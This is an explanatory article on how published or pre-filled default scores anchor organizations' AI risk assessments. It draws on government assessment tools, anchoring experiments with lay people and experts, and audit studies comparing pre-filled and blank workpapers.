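# Anchoring on published default scores in organizations' AI risk assessments

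## What a default risk score is, and when following it is a mistake

An AI risk assessment is an organization's judgment of what could go wrong with an AI system it builds, buys or uses. For each possible harm, the assessor rates its likelihood over a stated period and its severity, meaning how bad it would be. Many forms call severity "impact" or "consequence". The organization records these judgments in a risk register, a table with one row per risk, and uses them to decide which systems to approve and which safeguards to pay for.

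Suppose an assessor at an insurance company has to fill in a risk register for its new customer-service chatbots. In the row for leaks of customer records, the likelihood is already filled in as "2% a year" and the severity as "4 out of 5". The assessor can keep or change these numbers, but could easily confuse estimating the risk of these particular chatbots with deciding whether someone else's numbers look wrong.

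Aona, a software vendor, offers a register of this kind. Its *AI Risk Register Template* comes with 30 risks already written in, each with a description, example controls, a suggested owner and "indicative scores". Aona still tells users to score the likelihood and impact of every risk themselves, each from 1 to 5, but it promotes the template on the grounds that editing a baseline takes less time than writing one. TrustArc, a privacy-software company, builds the starting value into its program. Under the scoring rule in TrustArc's *AI Inherent Risk*, an AI system with two or more risk factors, such as the volume of data it handles, gets a severity of High, and a system with one factor gets Medium-High. The likelihood is "Possible" in both cases, and the reviewer can adjust it.

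A default risk score is a published or pre-filled rating of a risk, such as TrustArc's "Possible", that stands unless the local assessor changes it. A local assessment is the organization's own judgment of the risk, given its systems, uses and safeguards.

Before comparing the two scores, an assessor has to check that they measure the same thing, even if they share a label. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, which is how Aona uses the term, and residual risk is what remains after them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which Australian federal agencies use, instead defines inherent risk as the risk with existing baseline or standard controls in place, but before any new or additional ones. An office with good standard access controls could therefore give the same leak a lower inherent score under the Australian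 definition than under Aona's. Copying a score from one scheme into the other is a mistake even when anchoring plays no part.

### Why an assessor stays close to the default

Suppose the insurer's assessor keeps the 2% default or raises it only to 2.5%. One possible reason is that the default is informative. Its publisher may have seen many more systems than the insurer has, so an assessor who ignored the default would be discarding evidence.

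Another explanation is that seeing the number shifted the judgment. An anchor is any number or rating that a person sees before making a judgment. The anchoring effect is the resulting shift towards the anchor, compared with the judgment the same person would have made without it or with a different one. The shift can occur even when the anchor is uninformative, and psychologists disagree about what causes it.

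The assessor may also keep the number because keeping it takes no work, while changing it means writing a rationale and perhaps defending it to a manager. The tendency to keep an option because it applies if one does nothing is called the default effect.

Anchoring and the default effect often occur together, but a form's designer can separate them. A register that prints "2%" next to an empty field provides an anchor, but the assessor must still enter a rating. Software that records "Possible" for everyone who skips the question, without showing them that rating, sets a default without an anchor. A pre-filled form does both, because its answer fields already show ratings that the assessor can leave unchanged.

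An assessor with little local experience and a good published source should land near the published number, so closeness to the default is not in itself a mistake. A rating is in error only to the extent that it is closer to the default than the default's information supports. Anyone who calls a rating too close therefore first needs a figure for how close it should have been.

### How much weight a default deserves

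The weight on the default, *w*, expresses closeness as a number:

reported estimate = *w* × default score + (1 − *w*) × estimate from local evidence alone

With *w* = 1 the assessor has copied the default, and with *w* = 0 the assessor has ignored it.

To find the right *w* for the insurer, suppose that the published 2% carries as much weight as 50 system-years of evidence, where a system-year is one system in use for one year. One leak in 50 system-years is 2%, and this evidence can be written as a beta distribution, Beta(1, 49). A distribution Beta(*a*, *b*) describes uncertainty about a probability. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and *a* and *b* act like counts of system-years with and without a leak, so we can update the distribution by adding new counts to them. The insurer ran 30 of the chatbots last year and three leaked records, a local rate of 10%. Adding 3 to *a* and 27 to *b* gives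 Beta(4, 76), with a mean of 4/80, or 5%.

The weighted average gives the same answer. The default accounts for 50 of the 80 system-years, so its justified weight is 50/80 = 0.625, and the average is 0.625 × 2% + 0.375 × 10% = 5%.

The assessor, who has seen all of this, reports 2.5%. Solving the formula for *w* gives (10 − 2.5)/(10 − 2), or about 0.94. The excess pull, the part of the weight that the default's evidence does not justify, is about 0.31. The right answer would have been 2.5% if the default had rested on 450 system-years instead of 50.

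Now suppose the publisher set the 2% for older models. The insurer's chatbots run on a new model that can look up accounts and send messages unaided, so the older record seems worth perhaps 2 system-years of evidence about it. The starting distribution becomes Beta(0.04, 1.96). Its mean is still 2%, but new data change the estimate much more, so the same three leaks in 30 system-years now raise it to 3.04/32, or 9.5%.

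| | Default worth 50 system-years | Default worth 2 system-years |
|---|---|---|
| Justified estimate | 5% | 9.5% |
| Justified weight on the default | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| Excess pull if the assessor reports 2.5% | 0.31 | 0.875 |
| Error of a report of 2.5% | 2.5 points too low | 7 points too low |
| Error of a report of 10%, ignoring the default | 5 points too high | 0.5 points too high |

The bottom rows show why assessors shouldn't simply be told to disregard published scores. Ignoring a default produces a bigger error than relying on it too heavily when the default rests on solid, relevant experience, but a much smaller error when that experience is stale.

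This is why new risks are the hard case. The assessor's screen looks the same in both columns: the same 2%, the same three leaks. The difference lies in how far experience with older models carries over to the new one, and a bare score gives no hint of that. Local evidence is usually thin at this stage too. Imagine that the insurer had run one chatbot for one year and it had leaked. With the 50-year default the justified estimate is 2/51, about 4%. With the 2-year default it is 1.04/3, about 35%. An assessor who can't say which default applies can't choose between those answers, and the printed 2% is a comfortable place to stay. (Before any local experience at all, both versions give 2%, so keeping the number is no error. Being confident in it would be, in the second case.)

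The benchmark has weaknesses too. It treats system-years as independent, but 30 chatbots that share one model may well fail together, in which case their 30 system-years provide less evidence than 30 independent ones. It counts only the leaks that somebody noticed. The choice between "worth 50" and "worth 2" is also a judgment, and an assessor who wants a low number can get one by giving the default more weight. Severity is even harder to estimate, because a handful of incidents is little evidence of how bad the worst one could be.

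If the local rate had also been 2%, an observer could learn nothing about *w* from a report of 2%, because the formula would involve dividing by zero. A register full of unchanged defaults is therefore ambiguous evidence. Researchers learn more by giving comparable assessors the same facts but different defaults and measuring how much their answers differ.

### Two governments that ask for a rating without suggesting one

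An organization that worries a default score would influence assessors too much can choose not to publish one. The Australian and UK governments have both done roughly this for their own departments, though they help assessors in different ways.

In the Australian tool, an officer rates eight risks of a proposed AI use, including unfair discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public confidence in government. For each risk, the officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence, uses a risk matrix (a grid that combines the two) to find a rating of low, medium or high, and explains the rating. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* defines the consequence levels in words. For example, a minor privacy harm is an isolated exposure of limited sensitive data affecting a small group, and a major one is serious misuse affecting a large segment of the population. Under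 the agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, officers choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, and the highest of the eight ratings applies to the whole use.

If every risk is rated low, the Digital Transformation Agency lets the approving officer end the assessment after section 4. If any risk is rated medium or high, the team must also complete sections 5 to 12. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement the requirement for the uses that the government's AI policy covers.

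The form that the Digital Transformation Agency piloted in 2024 had nine such questions and no ratings filled in. Its matrix rates a risk with a minor consequence as low if the likelihood is "Unlikely" and medium if it is "Possible". If the agency had pre-filled "Possible", as TrustArc does, every risk with at least a minor consequence would have started at medium or high, and the officer would have had to justify lowering it to avoid the full assessment. If it had pre-filled "Unlikely", risks with minor consequences would have started at low, and somebody would have had to make a case for raising them.

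Leaving the fields blank has drawbacks, as the pilot suggests. Staff from 21 agencies reported assessing 43 AI uses, and rated two of them high. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a particularly challenging section, and participants remarked that officers "don't know what they don't know". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* lists unfamiliarity with AI-specific risks among the possible reasons why so few higher-risk uses turned up, since officers may have rated elevated risks as low. A decent default might have helped those officers.

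It might not have, though. The agency offers other explanations, including a short pilot and few AI systems in operation. It also studied how the form was completed, not the content of the assessments, so nobody knows how many of the low ratings were wrong. Even on a blank form, an officer who answers "low" on every line can skip eight further sections, which is an incentive much like the one to leave a pre-filled number unchanged.

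The Digital Transformation Agency changed what officers rate because of the pilot. On the 2024 form, officers rated the risk after mitigations, so they had to judge the danger and the effectiveness of the safeguards in one step. The agency concluded that this made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. On the current version, officers rate inherent risk, which probably also makes ratings easier to compare across agencies, since they reflect fewer local safeguards.

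The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) gives teams numerical thresholds for scoring risks, rather than the descriptions Australian officers get. A team identifies its own risks, scores the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5, and enters the scores in a workbook that multiplies them. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, 3 means 20% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 80%, and 5 means anything higher. For impact, a financial loss under £10,000 scores 1 and a loss above £1 million scores 5.

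The guidance doesn't set a starting likelihood for particular risks. It does provide other ready-made material, including long lists of questions, suggested treatments and example statements of risk appetite (how much risk a department will accept), which departments are supposed to "adapt and replace". It also says that AI projects lack historical data for estimating likelihoods, and recommends combining service records, model tests, expert judgment and trials.

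The insurer's assessor's mistake would change the score on this scale. The reported 2.5% scores 1 and the justified 5% scores 2, so for a catastrophic impact the product is 5 instead of 10. But the likelihood table doesn't specify a period. A constant 5% a year scores 2 over one year, but over a five-year service life it comes to about 23%, which scores 3. Two teams with identical evidence could therefore enter different scores because they assumed different periods, and an outsider could mistake the difference for anchoring.

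Both governments may move away from blank ratings. The UK's Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep logs of their AI risks and share them with a central team, which is also preparing common scenarios. If those scenarios come with ratings, the next department to use them will see default scores. British officials can already work from drafts when they assess fraud risk. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* uses a language model to write a preliminary assessment from documents that the user supplies. In the Australian state of New South Wales, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, a new framework instead replaces lengthy self-assessments with a process that "automatically" determines how much oversight a system needs. Officials presumably still exercise some judgment in the answers they enter.

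## Laboratory experiments on anchoring, with lay people and with experts

For half a century, psychologists have studied anchoring by showing different numbers to similar groups of people and then asking every group the same question. In the best-known experiment, in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage themselves. According to Plous's chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

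The wheel had no connection with the United Nations, so any weight that people gave its number was a mistake.

### Measuring the pull

Researchers often express the result of such an experiment as an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors.

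The index is also an estimate of *w*, the weight on the default. Suppose both groups would have given the same estimate *e* without an anchor, and both put the weight *w* on the number they saw. Their answers are then *w* × high anchor + (1 − *w*) × *e* and *w* × low anchor + (1 − *w*) × *e*. The difference is *w* × (high anchor − low anchor), and dividing it by the gap between the anchors gives *w*. Because *e* cancels out, the experimenter doesn't need to know what people would have said without an anchor. In the wheel experiment, all of the 0.36 is excess pull.

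This shortcut assumes that high and low anchors shift estimates by the same amount, which can be checked only with a group that sees no anchor. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) used such a group to choose the anchors as well. They set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the group's answers, so that each was low or high by the standards of people similar to the participants.

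### Half a century of results

Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, gathered 2,601 effect sizes from this literature, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect of a high anchor against a low one was a Hedges' *g* (the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations) of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average member of the high-anchor group gave a higher answer than about four in five members of the low-anchor group.

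That is a large effect, but *g* measures the gap between the groups' average answers in standard deviations, not as a share of the gap between the anchors. If the two anchors are 40 percentage points apart and the answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.825 is a gap of about 8 points, and the anchoring index is only 0.2. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the same *g* is a gap of about 25 points, and the index is 0.6. The meta-analysis therefore establishes that anchors matter, but not how far a published score moves a typical assessor's rating.

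The results behind the average also vary widely. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, when the number was random, when it measured something other than the quantity in question, and when people came across it without comparing it with the answer. Effects were also smaller in experiments that paid participants for accuracy or tried to counteract the bias.

Such contrasts between experiments are hard to interpret, because an experiment that pays people may also differ from one that doesn't in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* therefore tested many of these features in a single preregistered project (one whose plan is recorded in advance) with 1,968 participants. Anchors had less effect when they revealed less about the answer and when participants received help in resisting them. They had more effect when they were more extreme and when people saw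 them while dealing with other demands on their attention. People who felt that they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring. A page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, and the same was true of paying for accuracy. The metastudy's result on payment conflicts with the meta-analysis's, and it is probably the better guide, because the metastudy was designed to isolate causes.

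The insurer's pre-filled 2% has most of the features associated with strong anchoring. It is in the same unit as the answer, is about the same harm, and seems to come from someone with experience. The form also prompts the assessor to compare it with the case at hand. The assessor may know little about the new chatbots and have forty other rows to fill in. Judging by the page-break result, moving the default to the previous screen probably wouldn't weaken the anchoring much.

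An anchor is extreme when it is far from the estimate a person would have given without it. A published score that once looked moderate can therefore become an extreme anchor when the technology changes. For example, a score of 2% that looked moderate for last year's chatbots could be far from what an assessor would otherwise give this year's.

A stronger anchoring effect can still be a smaller mistake, because an informative number deserves some weight and a random one deserves none. Suppose people give a random number a weight of 0.3 and a published score a weight of 0.5, of which 0.4 is justified. The published score has the larger effect, but only 0.1 of its weight is unjustified, compared with all 0.3 for the random number. Nearly all the research on what strengthens anchoring measures the total effect, so a form's designer can't use it to work out how much of the extra weight is unjustified.

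### What failed to replicate

The basic anchoring effect is well established, but some famous extensions of it are not. Several early experiments seemed to show that an unrelated number in the background could raise people's estimates even if they didn't consider it. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on a blog about replication, rejects that claim, and David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. An assessor is therefore unlikely to rate a risk higher because the form has a large reference number in its header.

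Publication bias is also a concern, since journals may have rejected experiments in which the anchor had no effect. Schley and Weingarten found extensive signs of this bias, but the anchoring effect remained large after they corrected for it. In *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of their work that combined the meta-analysis with the metastudy, the corrections made only a small difference.

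Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) pooled the raw data of 96 published and unpublished studies, with 21,359 participants in total, in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*. They found no difference in anchoring between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered studies and the rest. The collection contains only data that somebody was willing to share, so it can't rule out other studies that failed to find anchoring, though it would take a great many of them to cancel out the effect. The researchers are much less confident about who is prone to anchoring and why, because attempts to replicate links with personality, intelligence and self-control have repeatedly failed.

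### Why a number pulls, and what each explanation predicts

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, ask whether it is plausible, and if it isn't, move away from it until they reach the first value that seems acceptable. Suppose the insurer's assessor would accept any likelihood between 4% and 12%. The assessor would stop near 4% after starting from a default of 2%, and near 12% after starting from 30%. The less the assessor knows, the wider the acceptable range and the more the starting point matters. If the default already looks plausible, the assessor has no reason to adjust, so Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, thought the explanation applied only to implausible anchors.

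According to the selective accessibility theory, anchoring works through memory. Assessors deciding whether the risk could be 2% look for reasons why it might be, such as the access controls and the months without a leak. Those reasons are still fresh in their minds when they give an estimate. Someone who started from 30% would have been thinking about the three leaks. If this theory is right, a default distorts the written rationale and the choice of safeguards as well as the rating, and asking assessors why the default might be wrong should reduce the anchoring.

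According to scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how people use the response scale without changing their beliefs. A rating of 8% looks high next to 2% and low next to 30%. Two assessors who are equally worried about a leak could therefore write down different numbers if they saw different anchors, even though they want the same safeguards.

A fourth account links the strength of anchoring to noise, the random variation in a person's estimates. Someone who has little idea of the answer could give almost any estimate, so an anchor can shift it a long way, whereas someone with good data can be shifted only within a narrow range. If this account is right, defaults matter most for the risks that assessors understand least, and more local evidence reduces the effect even if the form stays the same.

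A printed number is also a hint that somebody had reasons for choosing it. Englich accepts that such hints matter in practice but argues that anchoring doesn't depend on them, because it also occurs when people generate the anchor themselves at random.

*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports a strict test of the first explanation, in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. If people move away from an anchor step by step in one direction, those with less time should end up closer to it. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint of about half or double the true length. Estimates averaged about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low ones, a very large effect, but limiting people to about two minutes for 30 rivers didn't significantly increase the difference. In another, 368 people answered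 general-knowledge questions after seeing what was supposedly another participant's answer. Those under time pressure took about 4 seconds per question instead of 10 but showed no more anchoring than the others. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

The usual anchoring effect did not appear in the remaining two studies, which used other ways of answering. When participants marked the distance between two cities on a line, high anchors led to lower estimates than low anchors. When they chose between two possible answers with a key press, the anchor had no detectable effect, though only 60 of the planned 100 people took part. Many AI risk forms ask the assessor to pick one of five levels, which is more like choosing between answers than typing a number, so effects measured with typed numbers may not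 carry over to these forms.

Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their estimates away from an anchor in only one direction, and suggest that people may move back and forth instead. Their experiments tested response times of seconds and minutes, while an assessor may have a week. Even so, their results give no reason to think that telling staff to take longer over the form would reduce the influence of the default score.

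The other theories are no better supported. Röseler and colleagues think earlier experiments had already falsified selective accessibility. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues still counted it and scale distortion as the two leading theories, and thought the evidence favored neither. The pattern in the metastudy fits adjustment and noise best. Its result on cognitive load suggests that moving away from an anchor takes effort. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that time pressure has no effect, unless people under pressure adjust faster.

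A form's designer can plan for anchoring before psychologists settle which explanation is right, because insufficient adjustment and noise both imply that a default has the most influence when the assessor is least sure of the answer. The metastudy's finding about knowledge is consistent with this. Assessors are unsure about new AI risks, so defaults are likely to have a strong influence on those scores.

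### Estate agents, doctors and judges

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of rivers or the United Nations, and nothing depended on their answers. People who assess risks for a living might be less influenced by anchors.

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale sent dozens of estate agents to inspect a house in Tucson, Arizona. According to Plous, each agent had twenty minutes to look around and a ten-page packet with the usual information, including recent sales nearby. The packets for a given house differed only in listing price, which ranged from about 12% below to 12% above an independent appraisal. When a house appraised at $135,000 was listed at $119,900, agents valued it at $114,204 on average. When it was listed at $149,900, they valued it at $128,754. The index is 14,550/30,000, or about 0.49, calculated from these averages because Plous doesn't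 give medians.

The index of 0.49 uses only the highest and lowest listing prices, but nearly all of the shift in estimates occurred between the lowest listing price and the next one, $129,900. The average estimate was already $126,772 at that price, and it was slightly lower at $139,900. A listing price also carries some information about a house, so part of the 0.49 may be justified. The agents' account of their own reasoning is harder to defend, because only about one in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment, found an index of 67% for professional agents.

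Estimating a patient's chance of a disease is closer to rating a risk. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, sent family doctors in Iowa a description of a 32-year-old woman, with deliberately mixed signs for and against a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blockage in the lungs. Each doctor said whether the chance was above or below an anchor of either 1% or 90%, and then gave their own estimate. The estimates averaged 23% after the low anchor and 53% after the high one. Telling some of the doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers made no difference to the anchoring.

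Brewer and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with HIV-positive patients, who estimated the chance that a sexual partner would become infected after a condom broke. The table lists these results with the others.

| Who judged what | Low and high anchor | Answers after each | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people: African share of UN members (Tversky and Kahneman) | 10, 65 | 25%, 45% | 0.36 |
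| Patients: chance of HIV infection (Brewer and colleagues) | 1%, 90% | 43%, 64% | 0.24 |
| Doctors: chance of an embolism (Brewer and colleagues) | 1%, 90% | 23%, 53% | 0.34 |
| Estate agents: value of a house (Northcraft and Neale) | $119,900, $149,900 | $114,204, $128,754 | 0.49 |

The first row uses medians and the others use averages. The questions differ too much to conclude from the table that doctors are more prone to anchoring than patients, but nothing in it suggests that the professionals were immune.

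More encouragingly, the two anchor groups chose much the same treatments, even though doctors who thought an embolism more likely chose more aggressive treatment. The treatment measure had only three levels, and most of the doctors ordered tests. Even so, the result is roughly what one would expect if the anchor had changed how doctors used the percentage scale but not how worried they were.

Even if anchoring distorts a rating but not the belief behind it, the distortion has consequences in an organization where the rating itself triggers the next step, as it does on the Australian government's form.

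Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, gave judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience the case of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. As Englich recounts, the file included a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and the instructions explained that the number was random. Participants who saw nine months still gave longer sentences than those who saw three. In a second version, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give the same two numbers. Although 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled the higher number gave longer sentences.

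In related studies, experienced judges showed as much anchoring as junior lawyers. The only difference Englich reports is that the judges felt much more certain about their sentences.

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants in total. In studies with a control group that saw no anchor, the average effect was *d* = 0.58 (Cohen's *d*, like Hedges' *g*, measures effects in standard deviations). In studies without such a group it was 0.91, presumably because they compare a high anchor directly with a low one, which combines the effects of both. The researchers report possible publication bias, and preliminary evidence that the size of the effect depends on legal expertise and on how relevant the anchor is to the case.

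Legal experiments raise the possibility that an anchor for one judgment also affects others. Englich cites studies in which a higher demand from the plaintiff changed both the damages jurors awarded and how likely they thought it was that the defendant had caused the injury. Bystranowski and colleagues, however, cite one of those studies as finding that a higher demand did not change jurors' view of the harm. If the pattern Englich describes holds in risk registers, a pre-filled severity could affect the likelihood an assessor enters. Limits can also act as anchors, since caps on damages have raised awards, according to Englich. A form that suggests no rating may therefore still contain anchors, such as the probability thresholds in the UK government's scoring table.

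Knowledge can reduce anchoring even though experienced judges are no better at resisting it, probably because experience in a field isn't the same as knowing the answer to a particular question. An estate agent who had sold the house next door last week would probably pay less attention to the listing price. A veteran risk manager who has never seen a particular model in use lacks that specific knowledge, but may still have the certainty that comes with experience.

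### Looking for people who resist anchors

The evidence suggests that no one is reliably less prone to anchoring than others, so an organization probably can't test its staff for resistance to anchoring and use the results to choose its risk assessors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined 41 studies in which 9,825 people had each answered more than one anchoring question. Someone who stayed close to the anchor on one question was only slightly more likely to do so on another, with an average correlation of 0.126.

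A long enough test can sometimes be reliable even when its questions are weakly correlated. By the standard formula, 17 questions with an average correlation of 0.126 should give a reliability of about 0.7, which many psychologists would accept. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) gave 78 people 17 varied questions. They calculated susceptibility in four ways, and the best score had a reliability of 0.15, although anchoring was clear on 14 of the 17 questions.

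Weber and Röseler explained anchoring to the participants beforehand and asked them not to let the anchors influence them. Because everyone received this warning, the experiment can't show whether it weakened the effect a little, but it clearly didn't remove the effect. An organization that wants to reduce anchoring will probably achieve more by changing its forms than by choosing or warning its assessors.

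### What the laboratory cannot show

Most anchors in these experiments contain almost no information, which makes it easy to detect when they influence answers more than they should. It also makes the experiments a weaker guide to default risk scores, which usually deserve some weight, and this is their main weakness. To find out whether assessors can tell a well-founded score from a poorly supported one, researchers would have to vary both the score and the evidence behind it, and compare the answers with a calculated benchmark.

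Small probabilities are another gap in the evidence. Suppose a default is 0.1% a year and the local evidence alone points to 5%. If the default gets the weight of 0.36 from the wheel of fortune experiment, an ordinary weighted average gives 3.2%. But people may think about small risks in ratios, such as "ten times less likely", and applying the same weight to ratios gives about 1.2%. Experiments with answers between 20% and 65% provide little evidence about which calculation better describes how people estimate small risks.

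Weber and Röseler included one small probability, the chance of getting four numbers right in a lottery, which is about 1 in 1,147. People who saw "1 in 2,065" answered with larger denominators than people who saw "1 in 637", so anchoring occurred here too. But among those who said they were guessing, the average distance between anchor and answer was 294 million. One or two absurd answers must have produced that average, so it is a poor guide to what a typical person does.

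Plous studied a question close to those that frontier AI raises. Between 1985 and 1987 he asked more than 2,000 people how likely a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Those who first considered whether the chance was above or below 1% gave lower estimates than people who saw no anchor, and those who first considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Neither familiarity with nuclear issues nor concern about nuclear war made a significant difference. Like assessors judging the risk of catastrophe from new models, his respondents had no record of past cases to count from. But they had no colleagues to consult and no decision to make.

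Participants in nearly all of these experiments had to come up with their own answer, even if it stayed close to the anchor. On a pre-filled form, people can leave the score unchanged, so the default effect may add to the anchoring effect measured in the laboratory.

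## Auditors whose forms are pre-filled with last year's risk ratings

Accountants who audit financial statements return to the same client every year and rate many of the same risks, often on a form that already shows last year's ratings. Researchers have compared such forms with blank ones in experiments with working auditors. Of the available experiments, these most closely match the situation of an assessor who is shown a default risk score.

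The auditor rates the risk of a material misstatement, an error or fraud in the accounts large enough to matter to people who rely on them. For each risk factor, such as how complicated it is to record the client's revenue correctly, the auditor chooses a rating and writes down the evidence for it. The rating helps determine how much substantive testing (direct checks of the figures in the accounts) the team does. If the auditor leaves last year's rating unchanged, the team may test too little and miss a misstatement when the risk has risen, or do unnecessary work when it has fallen.

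A wrong risk rating doesn't always lead to the wrong amount of testing, because auditors don't always base their testing on the ratings. Journal of Accountancy's *Audit smarter by reassessing audit risk* describes a habit, passed down through generations of private-company auditors, of responding to risk by testing the balance sheet heavily. In a survey covered in the same journal's *Risk assessment response processes for auditors*, only 41% of respondents had changed their overall approach to an audit in response to the risks they noted.

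### The same information on two forms

Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018), in *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments*, had auditors assess risks on a workpaper, the document in which auditors record their work and conclusions. Some workpapers already contained last year's ratings, and the others were blank. Auditors with the pre-filled version were less accurate on risks that had changed, because they were more likely to keep last year's ratings and to work fast. The effect was smaller, but still present, among auditors with a stronger preference for accuracy.

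Pre-filled and blank workpapers are both common in practice. Among the participants, 22% had used only pre-filled workpapers, 28% only blank ones, and 50% both. Audit software can do the pre-filling. Caseware's program, for example, copies risks and risk assessments into the new year's file, according to the company's *Carry forward an engagement*.

Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, gave the same task to 111 junior auditors from several firms, who had 14 months' experience on average. Each participant read about a client's current circumstances and rated 19 risk factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. The researchers counted a rating of a changed risk as correct if it moved in the right direction by any amount, and a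 rating of an unchanged risk as correct only if it matched last year's.

All the auditors could open last year's workpaper, with its ratings and reasons, in a separate file. For about half of them, the same material also filled the answer fields of this year's form. Within each group, about half were also told to focus on the direction of any change. The table gives the average number of correct ratings. Each row covers 27 or 28 auditors.

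| Form | Extra instruction | Changed risks (of 14) | Unchanged risks (of 5) | Total (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled | No | 7.39 | 4.57 | 11.96 |
| Blank | No | 9.82 | 3.14 | 12.96 |
| Pre-filled | Yes | 9.26 | 4.48 | 13.74 |
| Blank | Yes | 10.11 | 3.89 | 14.00 |

Without the instruction, auditors with pre-filled forms caught 53% of the changes and auditors with blank forms caught 70%. Random variation alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments.

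Both groups had the same information, so they should have given last year's ratings the same weight. The difference between them must come from the form. Bonner and Majors didn't measure how far each rating moved, so *w* can't be calculated from their results. But the results show that pre-filling increased *w* even though no evidence justified the increase.

The experiment also partly separates the default effect from anchoring. Both groups could see last year's numbers, which could act as anchors, but only one group could adopt them by doing nothing. The gap of 2.43 ratings is therefore mostly a default effect, on top of any anchoring both groups shared. It may include some extra anchoring, since a number in the answer field is harder to ignore than one in another file. Auditors with blank forms still got about four of the 14 changes wrong. Anchoring could explain some of those errors,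 but the experiment can't show how many, because no group worked without last year's ratings.

Many participants seem to have paid little attention to the form. When the researchers asked them whether the computer had copied last year's ratings into their workpaper, only 74% answered correctly. The main results hold without the participants who failed this check or a similar one about the instruction.

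### What a blank form costs

Auditors with pre-filled forms did better on the five unchanged risks, rating 4.57 of them correctly on average, compared with 3.14 for auditors with blank forms. The latter group changed almost two in five of these ratings. One likely reason is that the levels of a five-point scale are vague, so an auditor starting afresh may choose 3 where last year's auditor chose 4, even if they agree about the facts.

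Over all 19 risks, the blank form produced only one more correct rating than the pre-filled one, and even that depended on how many risks the researchers had chosen to change. Let *q* be the share of risks that have changed, and suppose auditors' accuracy on each kind of risk stays as it was in the experiment:

share correct with pre-filled form = 0.53*q* + 0.91(1 − *q*)

share correct with blank form = 0.70*q* + 0.63(1 − *q*)

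The two forms produce equally many correct ratings when *q*, the share of risks that have changed, is about 0.62. In the experiment 74% of the risks had changed, so the blank form produced more correct ratings. The pre-filled form would produce more if fewer than about 62% of a client's risks change in a typical year, which seems likely for an established company.

But counting correct ratings gives all errors equal weight. If missing a change does five times as much harm as changing a rating needlessly, the blank form is better whenever more than about a quarter of the risks have changed. Bonner and Majors suggest that audit partners might prefer pre-filled forms for clients whose risks seldom change, which is reasonable if the partner can tell in advance which clients those are.

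An organization that updates its own AI risk register every year is in much the same position as the auditors. If the insurer keeps the same chatbots, most of last year's ratings may still be right, and a pre-filled form helps prevent needless changes. But if it moves the chatbots to a new model that can look up accounts and send messages, many ratings may need to change at once, and starting from the old ones becomes a problem.

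In the experiment, last year's ratings described the same client, and the researchers had set them so that keeping them was correct whenever nothing had changed. A software vendor's default score of 2% never described this insurer's chatbots, so it can be wrong even in a year when nothing changes, and a pre-filled form would then preserve the error. Pre-filling with published scores therefore has the same advantage on unchanged risks only if the scores fitted the organization to begin with.

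### Why auditors leave the rating alone

Bonner and Majors proposed that auditors keep a default because they think their firm endorses it, they expect to regret a mistake less if it came from doing nothing, and keeping it saves effort.

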